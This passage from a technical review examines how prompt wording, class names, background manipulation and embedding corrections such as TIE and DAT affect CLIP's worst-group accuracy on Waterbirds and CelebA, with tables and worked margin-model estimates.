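The method still works fairly well in practice. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the baseline prompt, a randomly chosen template (averaged over three runs), the average of all 80 templates, and the template with the best separation.

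| Benchmark and model | Baseline | Random template | All 80 templates | Best separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 41.0% | 45.8% | 48.4% | 41.3% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 27.5% | 34.2% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 27.6% | 39.6% | 33.3% | 47.8% |
| Waterbirds, ALIGN | 50.0% | 46.6% | 46.1% | 47.0% |
| Waterbirds, AltCLIP | 37.2% | 34.1% | 29.6% | 42.6% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 68.1% | 70.5% | 77.5% |
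| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 68.9% | 69.1% | 67.6% | 76.0% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 74.0% | 80.4% | 75.5% | 83.9% |

The random-template column may be the most informative. These templates were not selected to reduce any shortcut, yet they raised ViT-L/14's score on Waterbirds by 12 points. That is nearly three times the gap between the baselines of *SAGE* and Lu and colleagues for this encoder, so an ordinary difference in template could account for the whole gap.

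Selecting by separation beats a random template in every row except the first, ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, where it does worse than both a random template and the full set. The team also found that individual templates' separation scores correlated positively with their worst-group accuracy for all five models, but reports this test only for CelebA.

A gain in worst-group accuracy also does not show that the selected templates reduced the model's reliance on a shortcut. The method raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 4.1% to 23.9% on VLCS, which combines pictures of five ordinary classes from four datasets and has no deliberately added backgrounds, so better templates can evidently fix other faults. On Waterbirds, the four group accuracies before and after selection would show whether the background effect had shrunk, but the paper does not report them.

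Its averages cannot fill the gap, partly because they follow a different convention from Peng and colleagues' averages. With all 80 templates, ViT-B/32 has a worst-group accuracy of 23.5% and an average of 92.7%. But the average could not exceed 91.5% if every test image counted equally, so the team probably used training-split weights, which give the mismatched groups very little influence.

### The words "landbird" and "waterbird"

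All of these experiments kept the benchmark's class names, which are also a problem. "Landbird" is a rare word outside ornithology. People who post a picture of a woodpecker or a sparrow usually call it a woodpecker, a sparrow or just a bird, so CLIP probably saw few captions that would teach it the category.

The category is also varied, ranging from hummingbirds to crows. It includes five species of kingfisher, several of which hunt over water, and two species called waterthrushes. A model with a reasonable representation of waterbirds might misclassify some of these species on any background. These errors would lower the bird effect, and might move the offset, without involving a shortcut.

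Worse, the class names contain the names of the backgrounds. CLIP's text encoder breaks unfamiliar words into pieces, so it may process "landbird" largely as "land" and "bird". The prompt would then match land scenery even if CLIP had learned nothing about where sparrows live.

Species names avoid most of these problems. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) used them in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* to test two models on Waterbirds. One was their own version of CLIP, trained on 12 million captioned images. The other, CLIPpy, was modified to better capture where things are in an image. The waterbird class was a list of 43 names such as "Horned Puffin" and "Mallard", the landbird class was a much longer list, and a third class was "background".

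Ranasinghe and colleagues also changed how the models reach a decision. They compared the embedding at each location with all three classes, instead of using one embedding for the whole image. They then discarded the locations that best matched "background" and used the rest to choose between the two kinds of bird.

| Model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
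|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, retrained | 71.7% | 38.8% | 48.1% | 80.2% |
| CLIPpy | 84.1% | 80.0% | 74.9% | 76.9% |

The study reports all four accuracies, so we can apply the margin model to them, treating the decision as a choice between two classes. The retrained CLIP has an offset of +0.13, a bird effect of 0.55 and a background effect of 0.88. For CLIPpy, the values are −0.11, 1.62 and 0.11. The offset is small in both models, so CLIPpy's improvement came from separating the birds better and responding less to the background.

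Both models used the same names and decision procedure, so the prompts do not explain the difference between them. The retrained CLIP is more useful for judging the class names. Even with species names, the background moved its margin more than the bird did, so the words "land" and "water" in the usual class names cannot be the only source of a background effect, at least in this model. The retrained CLIP had far less training data than OpenAI's CLIP, however, and may not have learned many of the species.

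Ranasinghe and colleagues did not run the same models with "landbird" and "waterbird" as the class names, so their study cannot show how much the species names helped. They warn that accuracy and robustness "vary substantially" with the prompts. A direct test would use one CLIP model with the usual decision rule, change only the class names, and report all four group accuracies for each set of names.

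### Words for "not blond"

CelebA has a similar problem, because captions rarely describe people by the hair colour they lack. Lu and colleagues' "dark hair" prompt leaves out part of the non-blond class, while the list of eight descriptions used by Sarridis and colleagues covers more of it.

But a list of prompts can also move the offset. If each image takes the class of its closest prompt, a class with eight prompts has eight chances to be the closest, while a class with one prompt has only one. Adding a prompt for "not blond" can then only move images into that class, which raises accuracy on people without blond hair and lowers it on blond people, whatever CLIP associates with gender. If the researcher averages the prompts instead, the offset could move in either direction.

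This could help explain why the two papers disagree about the worst group, but neither paper compares the two wordings on one model. Such a comparison should report accuracy separately for women and men, since a pure offset would shift both margins in the same direction by the same amount.

### Whether a bias in the text embedding is a learned shortcut

Some researchers would object to separating the effects of wording from learned shortcuts, because CLIP's text encoder learned from the same web data as its image encoder. If the embedding of "a photo of a landbird" is close to those of forest images, CLIP learned that association too, and the prompt only exposes it. *SAGE* takes roughly this view when it describes the bias as an alignment between the text "a photo of a landbird" and land backgrounds.

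The objection is valid for the background effect. A classifier that gives weight to trees when it should be judging a bird is using the wrong feature, and the resulting errors are the same whichever encoder the weight came from. But an offset is the same for every image, so it cannot be a shortcut in the usual sense. A mismatch between what CLIP classifies as a waterbird and the benchmark's list of species is not a shortcut either.

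A background effect can have either of two causes. CLIP may have learned during pretraining that certain birds appear in certain places, which is the correlation that the shortcut interpretation requires. That would affect many tasks involving birds. Or CLIP may have correctly learned what "land" and "water" look like, and the background affects its predictions because the class names contain those words. In that case, the effect would largely disappear if the user typed "sparrow" or "gull" instead.

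The evidence so far gives some support to the first. The background effect in Ranasinghe and colleagues' retrained CLIP persisted after the switch to species names. Kim and colleagues also found that "seagull" was the highest-scoring keyword for misclassified landbirds (3.10), ahead of "beach" (2.45) and "water" (1.51). Most of those images presumably showed water, so CLIP seems to associate the name of a seabird with water scenes even when the bird is something else. However, "seagull" contains the word "sea" and some backgrounds may include real gulls, which weakens this evidence.

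A simpler test would need no images. Researchers could take w, the difference between the waterbird and landbird prompt embeddings, and compute its dot product with the difference between the embeddings of "a photo with a water background" and "a photo with a land background". This measures how strongly the class prompts are associated with the backgrounds. They could then repeat the calculation with "gull" and "sparrow", and with an invented pair such as "waterthing" and "landthing". If the dot product were as large for the invented pair as for the real class names, but close to zero for the species names, the likely cause would be the "water" and "land" in the class names. The result would still need checking against images, because CLIP's text and image embeddings do not match perfectly.

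### Choosing prompts with labelled images

If wording can change the score this much, how researchers choose the prompt matters. A researcher who tries many prompts and keeps the one with the best worst-group accuracy has used labels for both the class and the background. CLIP's weights haven't changed, but the classifier now depends on labelled examples from the task.

Using labels to choose a template is a much weaker form of training than fitting a linear probe. Choosing one of 80 templates takes at most log₂ 80, or about 6.3, bits of information from the labels, whereas a probe adjusts hundreds of weights. But the choice can still matter when the templates differ by ten points or more. A template can also score best simply because its offset balances the two mismatched groups.

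The choice of template is also noisy. The Waterbirds validation split has 1,199 images, and if its classes have the same proportions as in the test split, each waterbird group has only about 133. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the winning template may lead partly by luck. Zhang and Ré chose their templates on validation images and reported the score on a separate test split, which prevents that luck from inflating the published figure. However, the figure still does not estimate the score a user would get from the class names alone.

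Papers define "zero-shot" differently. Kim and colleagues apply the term to prompts whose keywords came from the errors of a network trained on the benchmark, and they used labelled images to identify those errors. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues count a method as zero-shot if it does not train the model on the task, although their own method stores example images sorted by class. On Waterbirds it stores 56 images per group, which is enough to include every waterbird on land in the training split. They also note that the public code for Lu and colleagues' method computes its correction from the benchmark's training images.

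The selection step in *SAGE* comes closer to the strict meaning, because it uses only the test image and the class names. But *SAGE* chose its default of a single template by comparing worst-group accuracies for five values of K on Waterbirds and CelebA, which requires group labels. ResNet-50 did best on Waterbirds with five templates, and a user without those labels would not know that the default was the wrong choice there.

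## Experiments that change the image background

Changing the prompts changes the classifier but not the images. Background experiments keep the prompts and the bird fixed and change only what is behind the bird, so any change in CLIP's prediction must come from the background.

### The same bird on two backgrounds

The Waterbirds test split uses each bird photograph only once, so comparing landbirds on land with landbirds on water means comparing different birds. One set might contain harder species, odder poses or blurrier pictures. This is a serious problem in ordinary photographs, where a duck on land is usually standing with its legs in view and a duck on water is usually swimming.

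Waterbirds largely avoids the problem, because the procedure for building it pairs birds with backgrounds at random within each class. This is why *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), which regenerated the dataset, notes that its version may differ slightly from the original. Random pairing makes the two groups of a class alike on average, so the difference between their accuracies estimates an effect of the background. That difference can't show which birds CLIP would label differently on the other background, or exactly how many.

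A paired test can. The experimenter pastes one bird onto a land background and then onto a water background, at the same size and position, and classifies both images with the same prompts. Any change in the predicted class is then due to the background. The obvious measure is the share of birds for which this happens:

flip rate = birds whose predicted class changes with the background / all birds tested

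The group accuracies set lower and upper limits on the flip rate. Let L be the share of a class that CLIP labels "waterbird" on land, and W the share on water. If W is 40 points higher than L, at least 40% of the birds must flip. The rate is higher if some birds also flip the other way, from "waterbird" on land to "landbird" on water, perhaps because a particular pond resembles a meadow. Each bird that flips gets each label exactly once, so the flip rate cannot exceed W + L or 2 − W − L, whichever is smaller.

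Like accuracy, a flip rate can miss a large change in margin, because a bird far from the decision boundary may keep its label. It helps to report the average change in margin too. Another useful control is to swap one forest background for another, since some birds will also flip because of details of the photographs rather than the difference between land and water.

### Erasing the background

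Dai and Joshi used the dataset's masks to erase everything around each bird, then reran zero-shot CLIP with the same prompts. Accuracy rose on both mismatched groups. It fell on waterbirds on water with all three architectures they tried, and changed relatively little on landbirds on land.

When the background is replaced with a blank one, the two groups in each class become random samples of the same kinds of bird, so their accuracies should be nearly equal. The new information is how high that shared accuracy is for each class. Landbird accuracy ended up close to its earlier level on land backgrounds, while waterbird accuracy ended up below its earlier level on water backgrounds.

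Dai and Joshi infer that CLIP depends on the background more for waterbirds on water than for landbirds on land. They may be right, but an offset towards "landbird" would produce the same pattern even if the background affected both classes equally. Peng and colleagues' ViT-H/14 has such an offset, according to the margin-model estimates. Removing the background effect would lower its fitted accuracy from 95% to 88% on landbirds on land, and from 73% to 55% on waterbirds on water. Accuracy falls further for the waterbirds because more of them lie near the decision boundary.

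The blank field may also shift the margin in one direction, because few photographs show a bird with nothing around it and CLIP's encoder still has to represent the empty area. The encoder still represents the birds well. When Dai and Joshi removed the backgrounds and trained an ordinary linear probe, its worst-group accuracy was 91.12% with the ViT and 87.23% with the ResNet, compared with 72.27% and 61.37% on the original images. But a probe can learn to correct for a constant shift caused by the blank field, which the zero-shot classifier can't do.

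*SegDebias* gives a better idea of how much the replacement matters. Its method uses automatic segmentation to locate the bird, then adjusts the background until it is equally similar to both class prompts. The paper compares this with three simpler treatments, using OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

| Image given to CLIP | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.3% | 84.4% |
| Bird only, the rest masked out | 56.5% | 88.9% |
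| The rest filled with Gaussian noise | 33.9% | 60.2% |
| Bird on a randomly drawn noisy background | 64.3% | 86.2% |
| The rest adjusted to favour neither class | 71.6% | 88.2% |

The three simpler treatments all remove the scenery, yet their worst-group accuracies are up to 30 points apart. (The paper prints a gap of 18.3 points for Gaussian noise, but its own figures give 26.3, so one of the three numbers is wrong.)

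Because the averages count every test image once, they put bounds on the error rate for landbirds. With the bird alone, CLIP misclassified at most 8% of landbirds, so the worst group must have been waterbirds. With Gaussian noise, it misclassified at least 32% of landbirds. The noise evidently led CLIP to classify many landbirds as waterbirds, so it was no more neutral than a lake background would have been.

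The background can't explain all of CLIP's worst-group errors, because CLIP still got 43.5% of that group wrong when shown the bird alone. Those errors must come from the prompts, the blank field, the segmentation or the birds themselves. With smaller encoders, adjusting the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy only from 25.8% to 36.4% for ViT-B/16 and from 41.5% to 50.2% for ViT-B/32.

### Isolating the bird with better class names

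*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* reports a similar experiment with the same OpenAI encoder but different prompts. The team compared each image with "A photo of" followed by each CUB species name, then classified the image as landbird or waterbird according to the closest species. To isolate the bird, they used the ground-truth masks to make everything else grey and cropped the image around the bird. The two papers allow a rough comparison of the effects of names and backgrounds.

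| Class prompts | Original image, worst group | Bird isolated, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| "Landbird" and "waterbird" (*SegDebias*) | 45.3% | 56.5% |
| CUB species names (*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*) | 83.6% | 96.7% |

Scores are 11 to 13 points higher when the bird is isolated, with either set of names, and about 40 points higher when species names are used, on either kind of image. The comparison between names is close to the direct test of class names that Ranasinghe and colleagues did not run. It suggests that most of ViT-L/14's low score comes from the words "landbird" and "waterbird", though part of the effect of those words could still be a background effect, because they also name the backgrounds.

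The comparison is not controlled, because the two teams cut out the birds differently. Cropping also enlarges the bird and shows CLIP more of its detail, which may account for some of the 13 points. A test without cropping used AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes a mask as an extra input and still receives the background. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 79.8% to 89.1% when the mask marked the bird. However, the team used the correct label to choose among automatic masks, so someone without the labels could not repeat this.

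They also tried choosing the region where CLIP's prediction was most confident. This lowered the score from 83.6% to 78.6%, presumably because that region was sometimes part of the background.

### Flaws in the images and labels

Some Waterbirds backgrounds already contain birds, which could create a false background effect. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* tests this explanation. The team rebuilt the dataset without such backgrounds and used it to score a ViT-B/16 trained on part of LAION-2B.

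| Group, rebuilt dataset | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 94.8% |
| Landbird on water | 53.4% |
| Waterbird on land | 50.7% |
| Waterbird on water | 92.0% |

CLIP's accuracy still fell by about 41 points on each class when the background changed. By the limits given earlier, changing the background would flip CLIP's predictions for between 41% and 52% of landbirds and between 41% and 57% of waterbirds, give or take a few points of sampling error. In the margin model, the offset is almost zero (−0.07) and the background effect is 1.46, compared with 1.20 for Peng and colleagues' ViT-B/16 on the standard dataset. The prompts may differ, but there is no sign that stray birds caused the effect.

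This is also a case in which the background does explain most of a low score. The best single offset would raise worst-group accuracy by only about 1 point, while removing the background effect would raise it to about 76%. (The study then switched off parts of CLIP that respond to location, which is a correction of the model and not a test of the images.)

Some of the labels are also wrong. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) lists CUB species as "land" or "water" and puts the Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee under "water". All three are landbirds, and the same list correctly marks the Green-tailed Towhee as "land". The likely cause is a text search for "tern", which also matches "Eastern" and "Western".

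The group sizes suggest that Waterbirds itself contains this mistake. Waterbirds make up 23.2% of its training images. CUB has nearly the same number of training photographs for each of its 200 species, so that share corresponds to about 46 species, but Ranasinghe and colleagues list only 43 waterbird species. The three extra species would supply about 87 of the 1,284 test images labelled as waterbirds, or 7%. When CLIP correctly calls a meadowlark a landbird, the benchmark counts an error, whatever the background. The mistake therefore lowers accuracy on both waterbird groups and looks like an offset towards "landbird". Species-name prompts avoid the penalty if the researcher uses the benchmark's own labels to sort the names into waterbirds and landbirds.

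CUB has errors in its species labels too. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) used a corrected version and dropped 133 of the 5,794 test images because their true species was not among CUB's 200. These errors matter less when there are only two classes.

Pasting birds onto new backgrounds creates hard edges and birds of implausible size, such as a wren as tall as the trees behind it. These faults could explain an accuracy gap between backgrounds only if one background made birds harder to recognize than the other, as when a dark forest hides a crow. But poor visibility in forests would lower accuracy for both landbirds and waterbirds, so it can't alone explain why CLIP does better on landbirds in forests and on waterbirds over water.

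### Other synthetic images

CLIP's worst-group accuracy is much higher on some other artificial scenes. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) tested a very large CLIP model, ViT-bigG/14, on Waterbirds and on Spawrious, a set of AI-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of setting. Its worst-group accuracy was 31.5% on Waterbirds and between 79.6% and 92.4% on the six versions of Spawrious.

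Roder and Schweighofer attribute the difference to the many dog pictures in CLIP's pretraining data and to the lack of a strong correlation between breed and background. This must mean a correlation on the web, because Spawrious builds strong correlations into its own training splits. The class names could matter just as much, since "corgi" and "labrador" are everyday words that don't mention a background, unlike "landbird".

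Spawrious's lack of pasted edges is a less likely explanation. ImageNet-9 consists of cut-out objects in nine broad classes, such as dog and bird. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* reports that CLIP's ViT-L/14 classifies 91.9% of images correctly when these objects are pasted onto backgrounds from unrelated classes. This is an average, not a worst-group score, but it shows that pasting alone does not make CLIP inaccurate.

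Roder and Schweighofer also asked Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, whether each Waterbirds picture showed a landbird or a waterbird, and told it to ignore the background. Its worst-group accuracy was 70.6%, and it did significantly worse without that instruction. Zero-shot CLIP cannot follow such an instruction.

### Why faces do not allow the same swap

CelebA has no equivalent of pasting a bird onto a new background. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that gender in a photograph is a combination of many features, including beard, hairstyle, chin, eyebrows and makeup. An experimenter would have to change all of these without changing the hair, even though hairstyle is one of them.

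They add that CelebA's labels are inconsistent and partly inaccurate. Noisy hair labels make accuracy harder to interpret but would not affect a flip rate, which compares the predictions for a pair of images and needs no label. However, the pair of images is hard to make.

The nearest thing to a swap comes from *SegDebias*, which separates the hair from the rest of the picture and adjusts the rest to favour neither class. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 72.8% to 81.6%, while the average fell from 87.6% to 85.1%. (The paper links the lower average to blond women making up 49% of the test set. They make up 12%, and 49% is the share of women without blond hair.)

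This shows that something outside the hair influenced CLIP, but it may not have been gender. The adjusted region also contains clothing, lighting and eyebrows, and pale eyebrows are reasonable evidence of blond hair. The same problem affects the team's other test, in which they gave CLIP only the region outside the hair and found that the margin for that region correlated positively with the margin for the whole picture.

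They found the same correlation for the scenery in a random sample from Waterbirds. If that sample included the biased training split, even a classifier that looked only at the bird would have produced this correlation, because most waterbirds in that split have water behind them.

Delzer and Bender edited photographs of faces instead. The method they used changes a photograph in small steps until a classifier's prediction changes, while an image-generating model keeps the result looking like a real face. A person or a second model then checks whether the predicted attribute has really changed. In one example, the edit that changed the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" left the mouth alone and made a watermark more opaque, which suggested that the classifier was using the watermark.

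They applied the method to networks trained on biased samples of CelebA, not to zero-shot CLIP. With CLIP, a researcher could start from a picture of a blond man, find the smallest edit that makes CLIP classify him as "not blond", and check whether the hair had darkened. This would show which changes affect the classification without anyone having to define gender in advance. But the image generator also learned from photographs. If it associates men with short, dark hair, an edit meant to make a face more masculine may also change the hair, and the researcher couldn't tell which change affected the classification.

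The watermarks avoid this problem because Delzer and Bender added them to the photographs and could vary them without changing the face. This allows a true swap, but CLIP has no obvious reason to have learned the watermark as a shortcut.

### What a changed answer does not explain

When CLIP's label for a bird flips with the background, the background caused the change, but the flip does not show how CLIP came to use the background. A pretraining correlation between birds and places would produce flips, as would the words "land" and "water" in the class names. The species-name results suggest that these words are not the only cause, since isolating the bird still raised the score when hardly any class names mentioned land or water. However, cropping could account for some of that gain, and the experiment did not examine the pretraining data.

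Even when changing the background flips CLIP's prediction, using the background can still help CLIP on ordinary photographs. Suppose that 80% of waterbird photographs and 20% of landbird photographs show water, and that the two kinds of bird are equally common. If a photograph shows only a distant silhouette over a lake, and the shape could be either kind, the bird is a waterbird with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. A classifier that uses the water will be right about such photographs 80% of the time, while one that ignores it will be right half the time. Using the water doesn't improve accuracy on Waterbirds, because half of each class has water behind it.

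These percentages are invented, but some background effect is useful wherever bird type and background are correlated. It becomes a fault when CLIP gives the background more weight than that correlation justifies, or when a user needs the bird identified regardless of where it is. To tell whether the weight is too large, researchers need to know how often birds and backgrounds occur together in real photographs, which composite images cannot show.

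## Experiments that correct the embeddings

Some methods change CLIP's embeddings and leave the prompts and images alone. Most are meant to remove the influence of the background. *SAGE*, for instance, describes one such method as removing the influence of the inferred background from the image embeddings. The papers that propose these methods treat a rise in worst-group accuracy as evidence of success, but it can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the background.

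In an extreme case, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues whitened CLIP's embeddings as a baseline, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 35.36% to 51.53%, while average accuracy fell from 80.64% to 53.07%. Random guessing would get about 50% on every group, so whitening raised worst-group accuracy by turning a classifier that was uneven across groups into one that was hardly better than guessing.

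### TIE sets one offset for each background

TIE, the method of Lu and colleagues, first embeds two texts, "a photo with a land background" and "a photo with a water background", and scales them to length one. Call these vectors v(land) and v(water). For each background, the method computes λ, the average dot product between that background's vector and the embeddings of images that have the background. It then corrects each image embedding u:

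corrected u = u − λ × v

The margin is the dot product of the image embedding with w, the difference between the two class prompts, so the correction changes it as follows:

corrected margin = u · w − λ × v · w

The last term depends only on the image's background. When the background is known, TIE therefore adds one constant to the margin of every image with a land background and another to the margin of every image with a water background. The difference in margin between any two waterbirds on land stays the same after the correction, so their order doesn't change.

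The puffin on a bamboo forest from the first section had a margin of −0.096, with w = (0, 0.8, −0.8). Suppose v(land) is (0.8, 0, 0.6) and λ is 0.9. Then v(land) · w is −0.48, and TIE adds 0.432 to the margin of every image on land. The puffin's margin becomes +0.336, so CLIP labels it correctly. The same shift moves a sparrow on land with a margin of −0.5 to −0.068, and CLIP still labels it a landbird. But a sparrow with a margin of −0.3 moves to +0.132, and CLIP mislabels it as a waterbird.

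Lu and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model of the embeddings, the best shift removes the background's average contribution. They prove this by placing the decision boundary midway between the average waterbird and the average landbird on each background. They also note that accuracy depends on the shift only through its dot product with w, so any other vector with the same dot product would give identical predictions, even one unrelated to scenery. The theorem therefore explains why the offsets help, but a gain in accuracy can't show that the embeddings have lost their information about the background.

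The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with the average in brackets.

| CLIP version | Plain CLIP | TIE, backgrounds guessed | TIE, backgrounds known |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 41.37% (68.48%) | 61.24% (76.91%) | 71.35% (79.82%) |
| ViT-L/14 | 31.93% (83.72%) | 61.60% (78.98%) | 78.82% (84.12%) |
| ResNet-50 | 35.36% (80.64%) | 34.11% (81.19%) | 52.96% (83.62%) |

The last column requires the true background label of every test image. Without labels, a variant called TIE* has CLIP guess the background by choosing whichever background text is closer to the image. For ViT-L/14, this cuts the gain from 47 points to 30. Wrong guesses reduce the gain because the image gets the offset meant for the other background, which usually moves it in the wrong direction. Lu and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly with the accuracy of the guesses. When a small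 network they trained on 1,000 images with labelled backgrounds made the guesses instead, ViT-B/32 nearly matched its score with known backgrounds.

On CelebA, where the offsets depend on gender, guessing reduces accuracy less, presumably because CLIP can usually distinguish men from women. ViT-L/14's accuracy rises from 73.35% to 84.60% with known gender and to 81.98% with guessed gender.

TIE does much worse with ResNet-50. Its worst-group accuracy is 52.96%, compared with 64.80% for Orth-Cali, an earlier method that changes only the embeddings of the class prompts. Lu and colleagues suspect that the background's direction differs between the text and image embeddings. This is plausible, because the size of each offset comes partly from the texts, while the size needed depends on the images. The worst group still consists of waterbirds, since 52.96% is 340 out of 642, and each waterbird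 group has 642 test images. If the average accuracy counts each test image once, at least 85% of landbirds were classified correctly, so the classifier is probably still biased towards "landbird" after TIE.

### The common part of a gain

The average of the two offsets moves all images in the same direction, as a change in the overall decision offset would. Only the remainder is related to a background shortcut. It moves land and water images by equal amounts in opposite directions, which cancels some of the background effect.

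The group accuracies that Peng and colleagues report for plain ViT-L/14 illustrate the split. In the margin model, the z-values are −1.67 for landbirds on land, −0.06 for landbirds on water, 0.55 for waterbirds on land and 1.44 for waterbirds on water. The best offset for each background makes its two groups equally accurate. Adding 0.56 on land gives 86.8% for both groups there, and subtracting 0.69 on water gives 77.4% for both. Worst-group accuracy would therefore be about 77%, compared with 52.5% with no offset and 62% with the best single offset.

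This is close to TIE's 78.82%, but it is only an illustration, since the two papers' baselines for plain ViT-L/14 are 21 points apart.

The two shifts average −0.065 and differ from that average by 0.625 in opposite directions. The next table shows the results of applying the average shift and the remaining differences separately for all four of Peng and colleagues' models.

| CLIP model | Plain CLIP | Common part only | Cancelling part only | Both |
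|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 35% | 44% | 63% | 72% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51% | 55% | 68% | 76% |
| ViT-L/14 | 53% | 55% | 75% | 77% |
| ViT-H/14 | 41% | 52% | 50% | 70% |

For ViT-L/14, nearly all of the gain comes from cancelling the background effect. For ViT-H/14, the common part alone adds 11 points and the cancelling part alone adds 9, but together they add 29. No fixed share of that gain belongs to the background, because each part is worth more once the other is in place. (The "both" figures differ from the earlier estimates for removing the background effect, which let the shift differ between landbirds and waterbirds. One offset per background can't do that.)

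Hasanebrahimi and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the common part in real scores. They centred the embeddings by subtracting the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average text embedding from every text embedding. The image subtraction adds the same constant to every margin, and the text subtraction leaves w, the difference between the two class prompts, unchanged. So unless the texts are rescaled unequally afterwards, centring only shifts every margin by the same amount, and it uses no information about which image has which background.

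| CLIP version | Gain from centring (points) | Gain from TIE, backgrounds known (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 5.8 | 30.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 21.7 | 46.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 10.4 | 17.6 |

The plain CLIP baselines are identical, so the columns are comparable. Centring achieves almost half of TIE's gain for ViT-L/14 and more than half for ResNet-50, even though it doesn't choose the best constant. Judging by the decimals, the worst group after centring consists of landbirds for both encoders, so an offset slightly more favourable to "landbird" would have scored higher.

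TIE may use a different common offset, so this does not mean that a common offset accounts for half of TIE's gain. Lu and colleagues could settle this by publishing the constants that TIE adds on land and on water for each encoder. If the two constants were equal and opposite, the whole correction would act on the background effect.

### Density-Aware Translation and its reference images

TIE changes every image with the same background in the same way. Density-Aware Translation (DAT), by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, can treat each image differently because it compares the image with labelled examples. For Waterbirds, it chooses 56 reference images from each of the four groups in the training split so that their average embedding is close to the group's average. It then classifies a test image in three steps.

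1. It computes the image's similarity to four group prompts, such as "a photo of a waterbird in land".
2. For each group, it finds the ten reference images closest to the test image and computes a sparsity score, D. This compares the test image's distance to its tenth-nearest reference image with the same distance for each of those ten neighbours. D is about 1 if the image fits in among the references and larger if it lies outside them.
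3. It divides each similarity by D raised to a power, which is 10 for Waterbirds. It also averages each class's two corrected scores with the similarity to the plain class prompt, then picks the class with the highest score of either kind.

Raising the sparsity scores to the power of 10 gives the reference images great influence. Suppose a puffin in a forest has a similarity of 0.25 to "landbird in water" and 0.24 to "waterbird in land", with sparsity scores of 1.10 and 1.05. The corrected scores are 0.25 / 1.10^10 = 0.10 and 0.24 / 1.05^10 = 0.15, so a small difference in how well the image fits the references changes the prediction from the first group to the second.

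DAT raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy to 83.33% and its average to 89.57%. ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50 both reached 75.08%. On CelebA, where the power is 1, ViT-L/14 reached 84.94%, about the same as with TIE, but ViT-B/32 fell from 78.89% to 78.53%.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues attribute the gain to the geometry of the embeddings. They argue that cosine similarity ignores how a group's images spread out in different directions, and that the sparsity score restores this information. That may be right, but the references also provide 224 labelled examples of the benchmark's "waterbird" and "landbird" classes. DAT's results are within about 5 points of those of Dai and Joshi's group-balanced probes, which also used labelled images. DAT's gain could come from better recognition of the birds as well as from less reliance on the scenery.

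A variant called DAT* infers the backgrounds of the reference images but still sorts them by their true class. It reached 79.75% with ViT-L/14. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also assigned up to 15% of the reference images to the wrong group, which barely changed the scores. This shows that DAT tolerates some wrong labels, but not that it would work without any labels.

### Whether such a method is still zero-shot

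Hasanebrahimi and colleagues defend the term "zero-shot" on two grounds. First, under the standard definition, a model is zero-shot if it has not seen samples from the target task during training, and DAT updates none of CLIP's parameters. They use the reference images only to estimate the shape of each group. Second, they argue that rival methods need at least as much additional input. They cite TIE's use of the training images and point out that PerceptionCLIP can use large-scale image retrieval and a language model to build its list of backgrounds. One variant of ROBOSHOT learns a projection from unlabelled training images and a small labelled validation set.

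The second argument is a fair reason to compare DAT with those methods in one table. The first is insufficient, because a nearest-neighbour classifier also learns from labelled examples without updating any parameters. *PRISM* (2025), another paper on reducing bias in CLIP, puts methods that use labelled or unlabelled images in a separate category, which seems more informative than arguing over the word "zero-shot".

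How to interpret the score depends on whether the classifier would change if the training split did. Plain CLIP would stay the same, TIE would change slightly if it took its two averages from that split, and DAT would change much more because it compares each test image with images from the split. DAT takes the same number of images from each group, so its reference set does not have the split's 95% correlation. Its errors are therefore not evidence of a shortcut learned from that correlation, but its score no longer measures what CLIP can do with class names alone.

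### Gains for which all four accuracies are known

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) split ViT-B/32 embeddings into 50 learned concepts and removed those associated with the background. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 22.6%, and the gap to the average shrank by 17.8%. These summary figures leave the same uncertainty as TIE's.

Peng and colleagues report all four group accuracies after their correction, so we can use the margin model to see what changed. Their method estimates which image patches show the object and which show the background, and builds one embedding for the object and one for the background. It subtracts the background's similarity to each class, then scores the object's embedding mixed with many other scenes. These scenes come from photographs, other test images or written descriptions. The table uses the photograph version.

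| CLIP model | Worst group | Offset | Bird effect | Background effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 34.6% → 79.2% | +0.25 → 0.00 | 1.31 → 1.69 | 1.48 → −0.02 |
| ViT-B/16 | 50.9% → 70.9% | −0.24 → −0.30 | 1.58 → 1.96 | 1.20 → 0.32 |
| ViT-L/14 | 52.5% → 82.1% | +0.06 → −0.23 | 1.87 → 2.49 | 1.25 → −0.11 |
| ViT-H/14 | 41.3% → 63.4% | −0.52 → −0.53 | 1.31 → 2.03 | 0.96 → −0.15 |

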